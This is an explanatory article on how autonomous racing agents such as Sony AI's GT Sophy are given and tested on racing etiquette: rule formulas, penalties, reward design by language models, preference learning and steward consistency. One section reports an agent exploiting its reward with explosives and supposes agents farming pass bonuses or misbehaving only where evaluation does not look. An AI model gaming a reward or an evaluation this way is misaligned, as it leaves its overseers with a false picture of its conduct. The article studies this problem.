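| Only the defender | −2.10 m (0.00) | −1.96 m (0.00) | −0.52 m (0.00) | −0.64 m (0.00) |

On average, the attacker gets past only when both cars know the rule. The one-motion rule on the straight shows why.

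When neither car is given the rule against blocking more than once, the defender moves across once to block. The attacker predicts that the defender will block again as often as necessary, finds no way to pass, and stays behind. The defender breaks the rule in only 4% of runs because the attacker rarely gives it a reason to block again. It would do so if needed, so the low rate is not evidence of good conduct.

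When only the attacker is given the rule, it waits for the first block and then switches lanes, predicting a clear road. The defender blocks again, and the violation rate rises to 94%. The defender is no less sporting than before, but the attacker's lane switch gives it more opportunities to break the rule.

When only the defender is given the rule, the attacker never tries to pass, even though the defender would let it through after one block. A defender that always obeys the rule is then no easier to pass than one that was never given it.

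The enough-space rule is a partial exception. An attacker that hasn't been given the rule may still drive near the edge of the track, and a defender that has been given it must then leave the attacker enough space. The attacker therefore finishes closer behind a defender that has this rule, although on average it still doesn't get ahead.

Prignoli and colleagues found something similar with a different method. They simulated 100 overtaking attempts on the Modena circuit, with an attacker that could accelerate and corner harder than the defender. The defender always obeyed the right-of-way rule. The attacker got past in 96% of the runs when its planner took that into account, and in 29% when it didn't. Where the racing line crossed from one side of the track to the other, the planner that ignored the rule predicted that the defender would follow the line and close the gap, so the attacker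 gave up on passes it could have completed.

Together these experiments make a good case that a rule about space helps an attacker only if the attacker plans on the defender obeying it. They don't show how well this would work on a real track. Prignoli and colleagues gave the defender the attacker's planned path for the next second, which a real rival would not share. Huang and colleagues simulated six seconds at about 40 km/h. In a longer race, an attacker would learn after a lap or two whether the defender would block twice, even without being told the rule.

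Relying on a rule also carries a risk that is absent from Huang and colleagues' simulation. There, an attacker that wrongly trusted the defender lost nothing, since it ended up 2.10 metres behind either way and the program kept the cars apart. A real car that commits to a gap at 250 km/h may not be able to stop in time if the other driver does not recognise the rule.

### Who moved?

The one-motion rule is exact enough to test by hand. If the lanes are 1 metre either side of the centreline, cars in opposite lanes are 2 metres apart. That is more than a car's width, so neither blocks the other. Cars in the same lane overlap completely, so the one in front is blocking. In each case below, the defender stays ahead, and the figures are the cars' sideways positions at four successive moments.

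| Case | Defender | Attacker | Blocked? | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender covers the attacker twice | +1, −1, −1, +1 | −1, −1, +1, +1 | No, yes, no, yes | Yes |
| Attacker weaves behind a steady defender | +1, +1, +1, +1 | −1, +1, −1, +1 | No, yes, no, yes | Yes |
| Defender weaves in front of a steady attacker | +1, −1, +1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Yes, yes, yes, yes | No |

The first defender moves from +1 to −1 and back to cover the attacker, which is what the rule is meant to catch. The second drives in a straight line but still breaks the rule, because the attacker keeps moving in and out from behind it. The third swerves across the track three times without breaking the rule. It is never more than 1 metre to the side of the attacker, so the attacker is never unblocked and the sequence required for a violation never starts.

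The formula for a block doesn't account for which car moved. It uses only the cars' relative positions, which are the same whether a defender moves in front of an attacker or an attacker moves in behind a defender. It therefore detects a block without determining fault, in the sense a racing steward would use.

An attacker could exploit this by starting in the lane beside the defender, moving in behind it, moving out, and then moving in again. The second move in incurs a penalty for the defender, even if it has held its line throughout. A defender that knows the rule may therefore give up its lane to avoid the violation.

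The three rounds of lane choices leave just enough time for this. However, Huang and colleagues subtract a small amount from the attacker's score for inconsistent choices, mainly to remove randomness from its behaviour. This penalty also makes weaving less attractive, so their results may show little of the problem.

One repair would be to count a block only if the defender's own sideways movement produced it. Even that would need more conditions, because a defender following the racing line through a series of bends moves from one side of the track to the other without trying to block anyone. The test for a block also has no limit on distance, so a car 200 metres in front counts as blocking if it is in the same lane.

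*Hierarchical Control for Head-to-Head Autonomous Racing* (Thakkar, Samyal and colleagues, 2022) uses a rule that limits how many times a car may change lanes on one straight. The rule counts only that car's own changes, so a defender that stays in its lane can't break it, whatever the attacker does.

But this rule doesn't depend on the other car's position. It restricts the attacker as much as the defender, and a car can break it by wandering between lanes with nobody nearby. The one-move rule in Formula 1 concerns a defender who moves to protect a position, so an exact version would need to include which car moved and whether the move put it in a rival's way.

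Writing the rule as a formula introduced another error. The rule as described in words counts all of a car's recent lane changes on the same straight, but the printed formula resets the count to zero at any time step in which the car does not change lanes. A driver who paused briefly between swerves would never exceed a count of one, so a program that followed the printed formula would permit almost unlimited weaving. The researchers' program evidently does not work this way, since it recorded many illegal lane changes.

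### Forbidden or merely expensive

An engineer can put an exact rule into a planner as a hard constraint or as a penalty. A hard constraint removes every plan that breaks the rule, however much the car would gain by breaking it. A penalty only lowers those plans' scores, so the car will still break the rule when the gain is large enough.

Prignoli and colleagues use hard constraints, while Huang and colleagues use a penalty. In the latter's results, defenders given a rule never broke it, so the penalty looked like a ban. This was probably because they had so little to gain by breaking it. A car that is 2 metres per second faster can gain at most about 12 metres in six seconds, so if the program measures progress in metres, an illegal block in the basic example could hardly save the defender more than 12 points, which is less than the 15-point penalty. If a block could save a race win worth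 100 points, the same penalty would be too small to deter it. GT Sophy's collision penalties could also be outweighed by a large enough gain, since its reward function contains no outright bans.

In 2022, Thakkar and colleagues built a controller that combined the two methods. Once a second, its planner chose lanes and speeds for a series of checkpoints along the track. It discarded any choice that exceeded the lane-change limit or would probably cause a collision. It also let the car in front choose first, which made the car behind responsible for keeping clear.

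A second program then steered the car towards those checkpoints 50 times a second. In one version, this program was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, with small penalties for swerving too often and for getting too close to another car. The penalty for closeness was larger when the other car was in front, because the agent would be at fault for hitting it. In another version, the program was a simpler mathematical controller that did not account for the lane-change rule.

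The researchers raced these two against three controllers without a planner, in a karting game with a top speed of 15 metres per second. Each controller entered 400 races.

| Controller | How it handles the lane-change rule | Illegal lane changes per race | At-fault collisions per race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and neural network | Ban in the plan, small penalty in training | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| Planner and simple controller | Ban in the plan only | 1.14 | 0.66 |
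| Neural network alone | Penalty in training | 1.92 | 1.32 |
| Fixed racing line and neural network | Penalty in training | 0.20 | 1.15 |
| Fixed racing line and simple controller | None | 0.06 | 0.48 |

The planner was designed never to choose an illegal lane change, but the karts that used it still made some because the rule constrained only the plan. At top speed, a kart travels 15 metres between plans, so the planner often used an outdated position. When a new plan arrived, the simple controller swerved across the track to follow it. This controller kept closer to the planned lanes than the neural network did, and broke the lane-change rule nearly seven times as often.

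The neural network had learned to smooth out such jumps, probably helped by its small penalty for swerving. This suggests using a ban when the program chooses its plan and a penalty when it carries the plan out. But the two steering programs differed in much more than that penalty, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect.

The controller with the fewest violations in the table had no lane-change rule. It followed a fixed line around the track and seldom had reason to change lanes, so a low violation count can simply mean that a car rarely attempts a maneuver. This controller won only about a fifth of its races, while the planner with the neural network won about 90%.

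Engineers make only some rules hard constraints, partly because a car must always have a path to follow. If a rival swerves across the track, every available path may break some rule, and a planner that discards all such paths would have none left. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore divided the rules for TUM's car into two groups. Its software discards any path that leaves the track or exceeds race control's speed limit. It penalises but does not discard paths that come close to another car, risk a collision, or slightly exceed the acceleration that the tyres should be able to provide. Exceeding that acceleration is normally a bad idea, but it may be acceptable if it helps to avoid a crash.

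A ban on collisions would have covered only the collisions that the software predicted. TUM's car hit the car in front in 2024 even though its planned path avoided the place where the software expected that car to be. Before the final, the team ran extensive simulations of different overtaking situations and adjusted how its car dealt with rivals. It then won with a pass on the inside of Turn 5.

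## Can the balance between speed and good conduct be learned instead of tuned by hand?

The engineers of TUM's car had to decide how heavily to penalise a risky path, and GT Sophy's had to decide the same for contact. These weights largely determine how aggressive an agent is, and experts usually set them by trial and error.

Sony AI has tried two ways to replace part of the hand-tuning. One starts from a written description of the desired driving, and the other from people's rankings of recorded races.

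### From a sentence to a reward function

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, published in November 2025, describes a system that asks for an agent to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". The researchers kept this vague on purpose, to avoid building in their own ideas of a good reward. The system then works in rounds:

1. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o receives the sentence and a list of the variables that the game can report. It describes the parts of a suitable reward in plain English, then writes each part as code and suggests a weight for it. The system collects ten reward functions this way and asks for a rewrite of any code that fails to run.
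2. A filter keeps the five reward functions that agree best with comparisons from earlier rounds.
3. The system trains one agent on each of the five.
4. A second OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, compares the agents in pairs, using video and game data from the first lap or the first three minutes, whichever is shorter. The system ranks the agents by these comparisons.
5. One of the researchers watches the top agent and writes a comment on its driving. The comment, the agent's reward code and its training record go into the request for the next round.

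After four rounds, the researchers fully train an agent on the best reward function. People contribute only a short comment per round, but the search uses a lot of computing. Fully training GT Sophy takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStations. Each trial agent gets a fifth of that training, so 20 of them need roughly 40 days on the same equipment, or less if they train in parallel.

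The filter probably added little. The researchers later found that it needs around 100 comparisons to predict clearly better than chance which reward functions will work, and the system collects only ten per round.

### The race test

Each trained agent started last in four-lap races at Lake Maggiore against 19 cars driven by the built-in AI. The researchers trained five copies of GT Sophy and used as limits the longest time any of them spent touching other cars and the longest time any spent off the track. They assigned last place to any agent that exceeded these limits. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* had based a similar limit on a human champion's worst race.

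The researchers ran the full system and two reduced versions ten times each. One reduced version wrote a single reward function per round, and in the other a language model wrote the comments.

| | Full system | One reward per round | No human comments | GT Sophy | Expert player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs within the conduct limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Runs with a better average place than GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | – | – |
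| Average distance to the first car (best run) | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m | 318 m | 549 m |

By this measure, the full system therefore matched the experts' work on conduct in every run. It also achieved better results than theirs in three runs. The distances in the table make the automated versions look somewhat better than they are, because each is the best of ten runs.

The human comments seem to have mattered most for conduct. Without them, the best agent was still about as close to the front as GT Sophy, but seven runs in ten broke the limits on contact or time off the track. A few sentences from a person who had watched the agent drive apparently corrected faults that the language models had missed or failed to fix.

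The limits are easier to meet because the researchers ran 100 races per agent and counted only the middle half by performance. They did this to reduce the effect of the built-in AI's varying behaviour, but it also excluded each agent's worst races, where a serious crash would most likely show up.

### What "good sportsmanship" turned into

The researchers also sorted the parts of 200 generated reward functions into categories. All 200 functions rewarded progress and discouraged both collisions and leaving the track. Jerky driving was discouraged in 91% of them, and 59% gave a bonus for overtaking without contact. The tenth most common part, a penalty for overtaking off the track, appeared in only seven.

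None of the ten most common parts covers blocking, changing direction twice or leaving racing room, and none assesses fault, although GT Sophy's own reward does. GPT-4o was surely trained on plenty of text about these norms, but its instructions were to keep the number and complexity of the parts to a minimum. The only rule the request defined exactly was that a car is out of bounds if any of its four tyres leaves the racing area. GPT-4o turned a broad idea of sportsmanship into roughly the quantities that a game can measure easily.

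The comparison step could in principle catch what the reward leaves out, since a judge watching video can object to blocking. To check GPT-4.1's judgement, the researchers had ten people who knew the game compare pairs of agents without knowing the model's choices. The people agreed with one another 78.5% of the time, and the model's choices matched theirs 74.1% of the time. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement.

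That result is impressive, but it isn't evidence that the model can judge good conduct. Every judge was choosing the better agent overall, and because the agents were only partly trained, a judge could often choose correctly by noticing which one drove faster or stayed on the track. When GPT-4.1 had only the video, as the people did, its agreement fell to 63%.

### Scoring a reward against a ranking

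The filter used the trajectory alignment coefficient, which measures how well a reward function's ranking of trajectories, or recorded stretches of driving, matches a person's. For every pair of trajectories, a program checks whether the reward function gives the higher total to the one the person preferred. If the two rankings agree on *P* pairs and disagree on *Q*, with no ties, the coefficient is (*P* − *Q*)/(*P* + *Q*). It ranges from −1, when they disagree on every pair, to 1, when they agree on every pair.

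Suppose a steward ranks four recordings of a car catching a rival, and the reward is 0.5 points for each metre gained on the rival, minus a collision weight times the squared difference in speed at contact.

| Steward's ranking | Metres gained | Squared speed difference | Total with collision weight 0.5 | Total with collision weight 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Passes cleanly | 60 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
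| 2. Stays behind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Passes with a light tap | 60 | 4 | 28 | −2 |
| 4. Passes with a hard hit | 60 | 100 | −20 | −770 |

Four recordings make six pairs. With a collision weight of 0.5, the reward ranks five of them in the same order as the steward but scores tapping the rival above staying behind, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. With a weight of 8, the reward and the steward rank all six pairs the same way, and the coefficient is 1.

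A weight of 800 would also give a coefficient of 1, but the penalty for a light tap would then be 3,200 points, so even a small risk of contact could deter the agent from trying to pass. The coefficient is the same for both rewards because it is calculated only from finished recordings, while an agent has to decide whether to take a risk before it knows the outcome.

### Does the score help people choose weights?

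In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, first released in January 2026, Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people tune a reward. They asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. An expert had already chosen the better landing in 148 pairs of video clips. Six participants saw the coefficient each time they changed a weight, and five did not.

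The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final weights. Agents from the group that saw the coefficient landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other group, and participants in that group reported a workload about 30% lower. The groups were small and the results very uneven. Without the coefficient, four participants' agents never landed on the pad and the fifth's almost always did. With it, three participants' agents landed there at least 99% of the time, but one participant's never did.

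A high coefficient also didn't guarantee a good agent. One participant's weights scored 0.68 but produced agents that never landed on the pad. Another participant's weights and the game's standard reward both scored only 0.62, yet their agents landed every time. The coefficient is a useful hint during tuning, but it can't replace training an agent and watching what it does.

### Learning the weights from preferences

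Even with the coefficient on screen, participants changed the weights an average of 44 times. Muslimani and colleagues therefore developed a way to find the weights by computer. The coefficient is poorly suited to this because it stays constant until a pair switches from disagreement to agreement, then jumps. They replaced it with a smooth version called Soft-TAC. For each pair, the program subtracts the other trajectory's total reward from the preferred one's to get *d*, then computes tanh(*d*), which rises smoothly from −1 to 1. It adjusts the weights to maximize the average across all pairs.

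The tanh curve is nearly flat at both ends. If the reward is badly wrong about a pair, a small change in the weights barely alters that pair's value, so the pair has little effect on training. The usual method, which minimises cross-entropy, keeps adjusting the weights to fix such pairs. Soft-TAC is therefore less affected by mislabelled pairs.

Muslimani and colleagues note that Soft-TAC also ignores preferences that depend on context missing from the reward's features. This could be a drawback for learning etiquette, because a steward's ruling often depends on such context, for example whether the defender could have seen the attacker. If the reward has no feature for visibility, Soft-TAC may treat a careful ruling as a labelling error.

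The method worked very well in Gran Turismo 7 when the preference was easy to measure. The researchers ranked recorded laps by time, and Soft-TAC raised the weight on progress from its default of 1 to about 7. The resulting agents lapped Sarthe in an average of 271 seconds, compared with 276 with the default reward.

### Making agents more aggressive or more timid

Aggression can't be measured directly the way speed can, so for this experiment experts watched 79 recorded races at Sarthe, divided into small groups, and ordered the races in each group from most aggressive to most timid. This gave 118 ranked pairs. The program learned only two weights, one for passing and one for collisions, and the researchers left the rest of the reward unchanged. They reversed the preferences to train timid agents.

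The agents then started last in three-lap races against 19 built-in cars. The table gives averages over all 552 cars in the game, with finishing places numbered from 0 (first) to 19 (last).

| Style and reward | Passing weight | Collision weight | Collisions | Times off track | Overtaking attempts | Finishing place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, learned | 2.7–2.8 | 0–0.1 | 24.1 | 7.9 | 4.0 | 16.6 |
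| Aggressive, default | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| Timid, default | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 17.0 |
| Timid, learned | 0 | 2.2–4.9 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 18.2 |

The learned rewards changed the agents' behaviour. The timid agents hit fewer cars and finished further back. The aggressive agents had over twice as many collisions as agents with the default reward, but they made no more overtaking attempts and finished no higher. Muslimani and colleagues suggest that heavy contact spun them round and that leaving the track slowed them down.

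A racing fan might call a driver aggressive for braking very late and passing cleanly. The learned reward could not capture that style, because it could only put more weight on passing or less on avoiding contact. It did both, and the agents became rougher without becoming better racers. People provided the rankings, but the researchers' choice of two features limited what the agents could learn from them.

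The two default rows show how much people still affect the outcome after training. Both rows use the same reward weights, but the researchers selected aggressive saved versions of the agents for one and timid versions for the other. The aggressive selection had twice as many collisions.

The timid reward also has a surprising coefficient of about −0.27, meaning it ranked more pairs in the opposite order to the experts than in the same order. The researchers did not allow weights below zero, so the reward could give no credit for passes but could not penalise them. This is probably why it fitted the rankings so badly, although the agents became timid even without a penalty for passing.

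### Letting the user choose

The recorded races came from an agent whose aggressiveness can be changed after training. Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026) describe its training in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*. In each practice race, the program picked a random safety margin of up to 2 metres lengthways and 1 metre sideways, included it in the agent's observations, and penalised the agent for coming closer to another car than the margin allowed. A user can then set the margins for each race, and the same agent drives accordingly.

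In five-car races at Sarthe, agents with smaller sideways margins gained more places when they started at the back and lost fewer when they started at the front. They also had more collisions. At the front, they kept their places partly by blocking.

This spares the designer from choosing one level of aggression, but it doesn't remove the trade-off between winning and contact. The setting controls distance, but blocking also increases with closeness, so a user who wants close racing without blocking can't adjust the two separately.

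### Learning fault from referees

None of these methods learns to judge who caused a collision. Sony AI once wanted to train a classifier to do this but had too few labelled examples. Football researchers have far more, and *RefereeBench* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists one collection of 8,293 videos for judging fouls. *A Survey of Large Models in Sports* (2026) describes X-VARS, a system trained on fouls labelled by experts that gives a written reason for each decision.

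Xu and colleagues tested whether general video models can already referee. About 30 certified referees helped prepare 6,475 multiple-choice questions on 925 clips from 11 sports, none of them motor racing. In April 2026, the best models, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered around 60% correctly, compared with about 25% for guessing. The models were fairly good at noticing an incident and identifying the players, but weaker at applying the rules and finding the decisive moment. They also often called fouls in clips of normal play.

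Stronger models have appeared since, so the scores are probably out of date. But the tendency to report too many fouls would matter a great deal in training, because an agent penalised by an automatic steward for clean but close racing would learn to keep its distance, as early versions of GT Sophy did.

Another approach is to copy good drivers. *Behavior-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Credit Assignment for High-Performance Control* (2026) uses simulator data from professional drivers to train agents that drive like them. It checks whether an agent reacts to changes in the car's setup as a particular driver would. This tests driving style and gives little evidence of how the agent would treat a rival.

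### Can an agent exploit a learned reward?

A learned reward is still a formula, and training still favors whatever behavior scores well under it. Capobianco and colleagues saw a simple example in another game, *Horizon Forbidden West*, where they rewarded an agent for removing parts from enemy machines. The reward counted both detached and destroyed parts, so the agent used explosives, which often removed several at once.

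Some of the generated racing rewards could have a similar weakness. For instance, an agent could repeatedly overtake the same rival to collect a bonus for clean passes, unless the reward also deducted points for losing the place, as GT Sophy's does. The researchers do not report any agent exploiting such a bonus, but a language model writing reward code can make the same mistakes as an engineer.

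Matching a good reward closely does not guarantee good conduct either. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, the researchers took two generated rewards that had produced poor agents. They adjusted the weights until each reward's scores on recorded laps almost perfectly matched those of a successful reward, then trained new agents. One reward now produced better agents. The other produced agents that finished higher but collided more than the researchers would have expected from the successful reward.

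As with GT Sophy's fault rules, the weakness showed only once agents had trained on the reward. The best defence is probably to judge agents after training and feed those judgements back into the reward. The system that starts from a sentence does this every round, which is better than learning once from a fixed set of rankings. But its video model processes at most the first lap, and a person comments only on the agent the model ranks highest. An agent that behaved well early and barged past rivals on the final lap could pass this evaluation.

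*Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) offers a stricter safeguard. Engineers first write the requirements as exact formulas. A program scores each run against each formula, positive if the run meets it and negative if the run breaks it, then multiplies the scores by positive weights learned from people's preferences. Positive weights can't change a score's sign, so a run that breaks the overall specification can never rank above one that satisfies it, whatever people prefer.

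An engineer could use this to stop a learned preference for fast driving from outweighing a ban on ramming. But the guarantee covers only what is written in the formula, so if the formula gets wrong which car moved into the other's path, no choice of weights will correct it. Karagulle and colleagues have not tried the method on racing conduct. Their Formula 1 experiment used lap times, pit stops and similar data from earlier races at Monza to predict the finishing order of the 2025 race there. It put about 85% of pairs of cars in the right order when cars that did not finish were included.

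## How can anyone tell whether an agent races fairly?

GT Sophy's engineers found that an agent could avoid the penalties in its reward function and still drive badly enough to be disqualified. Researchers therefore need other evidence of an agent's conduct. They have six measures, but any of them can make an unfair driver look fair or a fair driver look unfair.

| Measure | What it records | A case it gets wrong |
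|---|---|---|
| Number of contacts | How often the car touches another | A defender swerves in front of a faster car, which brakes hard and just avoids it |
| Contact time | Total time spent touching other cars | A ram that spins a rival lasts 0.1 seconds, while harmless rubbing along a straight lasts 2 seconds |
| Closing speed at contact | How fast the cars came together | A gentle tap spins a rival who is already at the limit of grip |
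| Questionable collisions | Contacts that might have drawn a penalty, counted automatically | A driver forces a rival onto the grass without touching them |
| Stewards' penalties | Offences that stewards noticed and punished | Rivals back out of corners because they expect to be hit |
| Test drivers' opinions | How fair the agent seemed to the people racing it | A driver who has just lost remembers a fair pass as a rude one |

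### Fouls without contact

Suppose a defender is travelling at 60 metres per second, and an attacker in the next lane is 5 metres behind and travelling at 70. If the defender moves into the attacker's lane, the attacker has half a second before the cars hit. To avoid the collision, it must brake at 10 metres per second squared, about as hard as a good road car can. If it brakes in time, the first four measures in the table record nothing.

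GT Sophy had the skills to do this. Wurman and colleagues observed it blocking rivals and disrupting the slipstream for cars behind, but published no count of its blocks, fair or unfair.

Software could look for near misses by dividing the gap between two cars by their closing speed. Traffic engineers call the result the time to collision, and in this example it is half a second. But an attacker who stays in the slipstream until the last moment before pulling out may produce the same figure without anyone doing anything wrong. Stewards could use a near-miss count to choose which incidents to review, but they couldn't assign blame from the count alone.

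An agent's record can also understate its aggression if rivals hold back to avoid contact. Takuma Miyazono, one of the four humans who raced GT Sophy in 2021, described the July event in *Sony’s racing AI destroyed its human competitors by being nice (and fast)*, an MIT Technology Review article. He said GT Sophy had pushed the human drivers off the track a few times, and that they "had to hold back on the turns" to prevent it. Holding back probably avoided contact that would have counted against the agent.

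Collision counts also depend on how often an agent tries to overtake. In Muslimani and colleagues' experiment, agents trained to be aggressive had 24 times as many collisions as agents trained to be timid. They also made about three times as many overtaking attempts, so they had only about eight times as many collisions per attempt. Dividing by attempts makes the comparison fairer for attackers, but it doesn't help with defenders, who can drive unfairly without trying to pass anyone.

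Wurman and colleagues also do not publish the rule they use to count questionable collisions. The rule must assign blame based on things like the cars' positions and speeds, much as the unsporting-collision penalty in GT Sophy's reward did. If the two rules are similar, agents trained with that penalty would score well partly because they had practised avoiding the kinds of collisions being counted.

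### How Sony AI chose its agent

Training did not produce a single finished agent. Even after GT Sophy had stopped improving overall, its skills kept fluctuating, so one saved version might be slightly better at slipstream passes and slightly worse in a chicane than the version before it. The team had thousands of saved versions and chose between them in five stages:

1. Each version drove one race against other AI agents. A program kept those with the best trade-offs between lap time, leaving the course and collisions. It discarded a version only if another was at least as good on all of these and better on at least one.
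2. The remaining versions went through a set of test scenarios that the team called an "n-athlon". These measured lap speed and skills such as starting a race and using the slipstream, and the team combined the scores in a ranked spreadsheet.
3. A committee looked at the spreadsheet, plots and videos, and picked a few versions that seemed the most competitive and the best behaved.
4. Those versions raced each other in a round-robin tournament, with the same team scoring as the real event. The committee used the scores and collision figures to choose the versions most likely to beat the humans without incurring many penalties.
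5. Test drivers at Polyphony Digital raced the finalists in short races, and their opinions counted towards the final decision.

The first stage could not remove rough drivers by itself, because the version with the fastest laps always passes this kind of filter, however many cars it hits.

A single race also leaves a lot to luck. If 1,000 versions all averaged two collisions a race, and the collisions happened at random, about 135 would have none in their first race. The later stages helped by retesting the survivors.

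People made the decisions from the third stage onwards, and they could reject an agent for conduct that no program had counted. But GT Sophy's etiquette therefore partly reflected the committee's own standards. Elia Kaufmann, a robotics researcher at the University of Zurich who was not part of the project, pointed out in the MIT Technology Review article that the researchers decided "what is good racing etiquette or not".

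According to Sony AI, the published experiments on practice opponents used the final version of each baseline agent from training instead of the best version picked by hand. Those results are evidence about the training method, and they may understate how well the hand-picked agent behaved.

The gentler starting policy that the team chose for Sarthe in October drove only the first 2,100 metres, about 2% of the seven-lap race, but the cars were closest together there. An average over the whole race would barely reflect that policy's conduct.

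### The two events in 2021

Each event had three races, with four GT Sophy cars against four humans. The winner of a race scored 10 points and the last car scored 1, and points counted double at Sarthe.

| | 2 July 2021 | 21 October 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Team score | Humans 86, GT Sophy 70 | GT Sophy 104, humans 52 |
| What the conduct figures cover | Collisions in the whole event | Collisions at Sarthe only |
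| GT Sophy | Two infractions, one warning | Two penalties |
| Humans | One infraction | One penalty, two warnings |

The July figures come from Sony AI and the October figures from Wurman and colleagues, who say Sarthe had the most incidents of the three October races. Both sides also received several smaller penalties there for leaving the course, especially in the final chicane.

GT Sophy received two collision infractions across all the July races and at least two collision penalties in October. These figures don't support the MIT Technology Review article's claim that learning to avoid penalties "made all the difference" in October.

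Miyazono nevertheless noticed a big change. He said that in October, GT Sophy left "just enough space" for the other car when two cars entered a corner side by side. He may well be right, since the drivers could now stay in corners where they had previously held back, and stewards' counts would not show that. But this is the opinion of one driver, who knew he was racing a machine.

GT Sophy may also have had fewer chances to misbehave in October, because a car well ahead of the others is not close enough to hit them. The agent's cars finished first and second in all three races, and Wurman and colleagues note that the humans could not catch GT Sophy once it had a small lead.

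### What a few races can show

The counts are too small to show which side drove more fairly. In each column, GT Sophy has two collision penalties or infractions and the humans have one. If both sides were equally likely to offend, GT Sophy would receive at least two of the three half the time. The combined total is four against two, and a result at least that bad for GT Sophy would happen by chance about a third of the time.

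If GT Sophy committed offences twice as often as the humans, a standard statistical test would need about 70 penalties to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At three penalties an event, that would take about 23 events.

Rare offences are even harder to find. An agent that does something dangerous once in every 50 races has a 94% chance of getting through three races without doing it. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one race in 100, a tester would need to see about 300 races without an offence.

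Formula 1's record suggests that punished collisions can be rare among professionals. The Race's *The data that busts F1 2025 stewarding myths* reports that stewards gave 17 five- or ten-second penalties for causing a collision over 22 race weekends in the 2025 season, up to the Qatar Grand Prix. With 20 cars in the field, that is less than one per car. A new driver could race for most of a season without such a penalty and still be worse than average.

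Races between agents can provide much larger samples. Wurman and colleagues ran 100 four-against-four races between two GT Sophy policies to map where on the Sarthe track the agent could pass. A tester could count contacts in similar races, but the count would measure how the agent treats other agents, not people.

### How consistent are stewards?

Stewards' penalties are the closest thing racing has to an official measure of conduct. A tester who uses them to judge agents needs to know how often another panel would reach the same verdict.

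The Race reports that the Formula 1 stewards received 509 cases in 2025 before the Qatar Grand Prix, investigated 405 and imposed penalties in 153. The drivers and the FIA chose only five incidents to discuss at their annual meeting, less than 1% of the cases. The Race concludes that people exaggerate the system's failings.

However, many of the 509 cases required little judgement, such as speeding in the pit lane, which officials can measure. The five incidents were also a selection of the most debated ones, not a count of every mistake. Two of them were penalties for causing a collision, given to Carlos Sainz at Zandvoort and Oscar Piastri in Brazil. The stewards later cancelled Sainz's penalty, and The Race thinks even the FIA would now probably accept that Piastri deserved five seconds at most, instead of ten. These are 2 of the 17 penalties for causing a collision, or about 12%. That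 figure is more relevant to judgements of fault than 1%, though it comes from a very small sample.

Drivers often complain that stewards treat similar incidents differently. In Las Vegas, the race after Brazil, the stewards did not penalise Liam Lawson for sliding into Piastri. According to *How Austin exposed the flaws*, after the 2024 Austin race Lando Norris pointed to that year's race in Austria, where Max Verstappen had kept the lead by running off the track and the stewards had not investigated. RaceFans reported Lewis Hamilton as saying that Michael Masi, then the race director, had told drivers to expect some variation between stewards.

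Verdicts are likely to vary somewhat because the panel changes between races. The Race describes a pool of four chairs, three former drivers and five other FIA stewards. Each race has one from each group, which allows 60 combinations, plus a steward from a national motorsport body. The FIA tries to limit the differences through annual training and by usually keeping one steward from the previous race. PlanetF1's *FIA data highlights frequency of ‘controversial’ F1 penalties* reports that the panel gives great weight to the former driver's opinion in driving incidents, so a verdict may depend heavily on which of the three former drivers is on duty.

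The FIA's planned full-time stewards may help, but only a small number will join the existing pool in 2027, according to Formula 1.

Comparing similar incidents cannot show exactly how consistent the stewards are, because the details always differ. A better test would be to give the same recordings to several panels working separately and compare their verdicts. The FIA's quiz for drivers in November 2026 was a small step towards this.

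The raw rate of agreement would make the panels look better than they are. In 2025 the stewards imposed a penalty in 38% of the incidents they investigated. Two panels that each penalised 38% of incidents at random would agree 53% of the time, because both would often happen to impose no penalty. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

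Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two panels agreed on 80% of incidents, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.53)/(1 − 0.53), or about 0.57. That is well above chance, but the verdict on one incident in five would still depend on which panel judged it.

A tester can record how many stewards would penalise a move, such as seven out of ten, rather than assume that every incident has one correct answer. The tester can then compare that figure with the figures for human drivers' moves. This would distinguish an agent that keeps making moves on which stewards disagree from one that always leaves plenty of room, even if a single panel happened to penalise neither.

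### What software can judge

The FIA has greatly expanded its use of automatic detection. After the disputed end of the 2021 season, it set up a remote centre in Geneva to support race officials, starting with four people in a converted meeting room. The latest version of the centre, at Biggin Hill near London, has been fully operational since August 2026. According to Times of Oman's *FIA president Mohammed Ben Sulayem heralds major investment in race management* (2026), analysts there use more than 140 audio and video feeds, and software tags radio messages and flags possible incidents.

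That announcement lists offences that officials can mostly measure, such as jump starts, cars out of position on the grid, breaches of track limits and pit lane offences. It does not mention any software for deciding who caused a collision.

People check the results even when an offence can be measured. Mitchell (2026), in *FIA Race Operations Centre*, reports that the sensors in the grid boxes can miss a car that is out of position, so analysts also watch video. For track limits, software flags a possible breach and an analyst checks it using special camera angles. The FIA used to assign one person to watch each corner. Tim Malyon, its sporting director, said that after two hours, "you get pretty cross-eyed". Software is very useful for this task because it isn't subject to fatigue and the offence is exactly defined.

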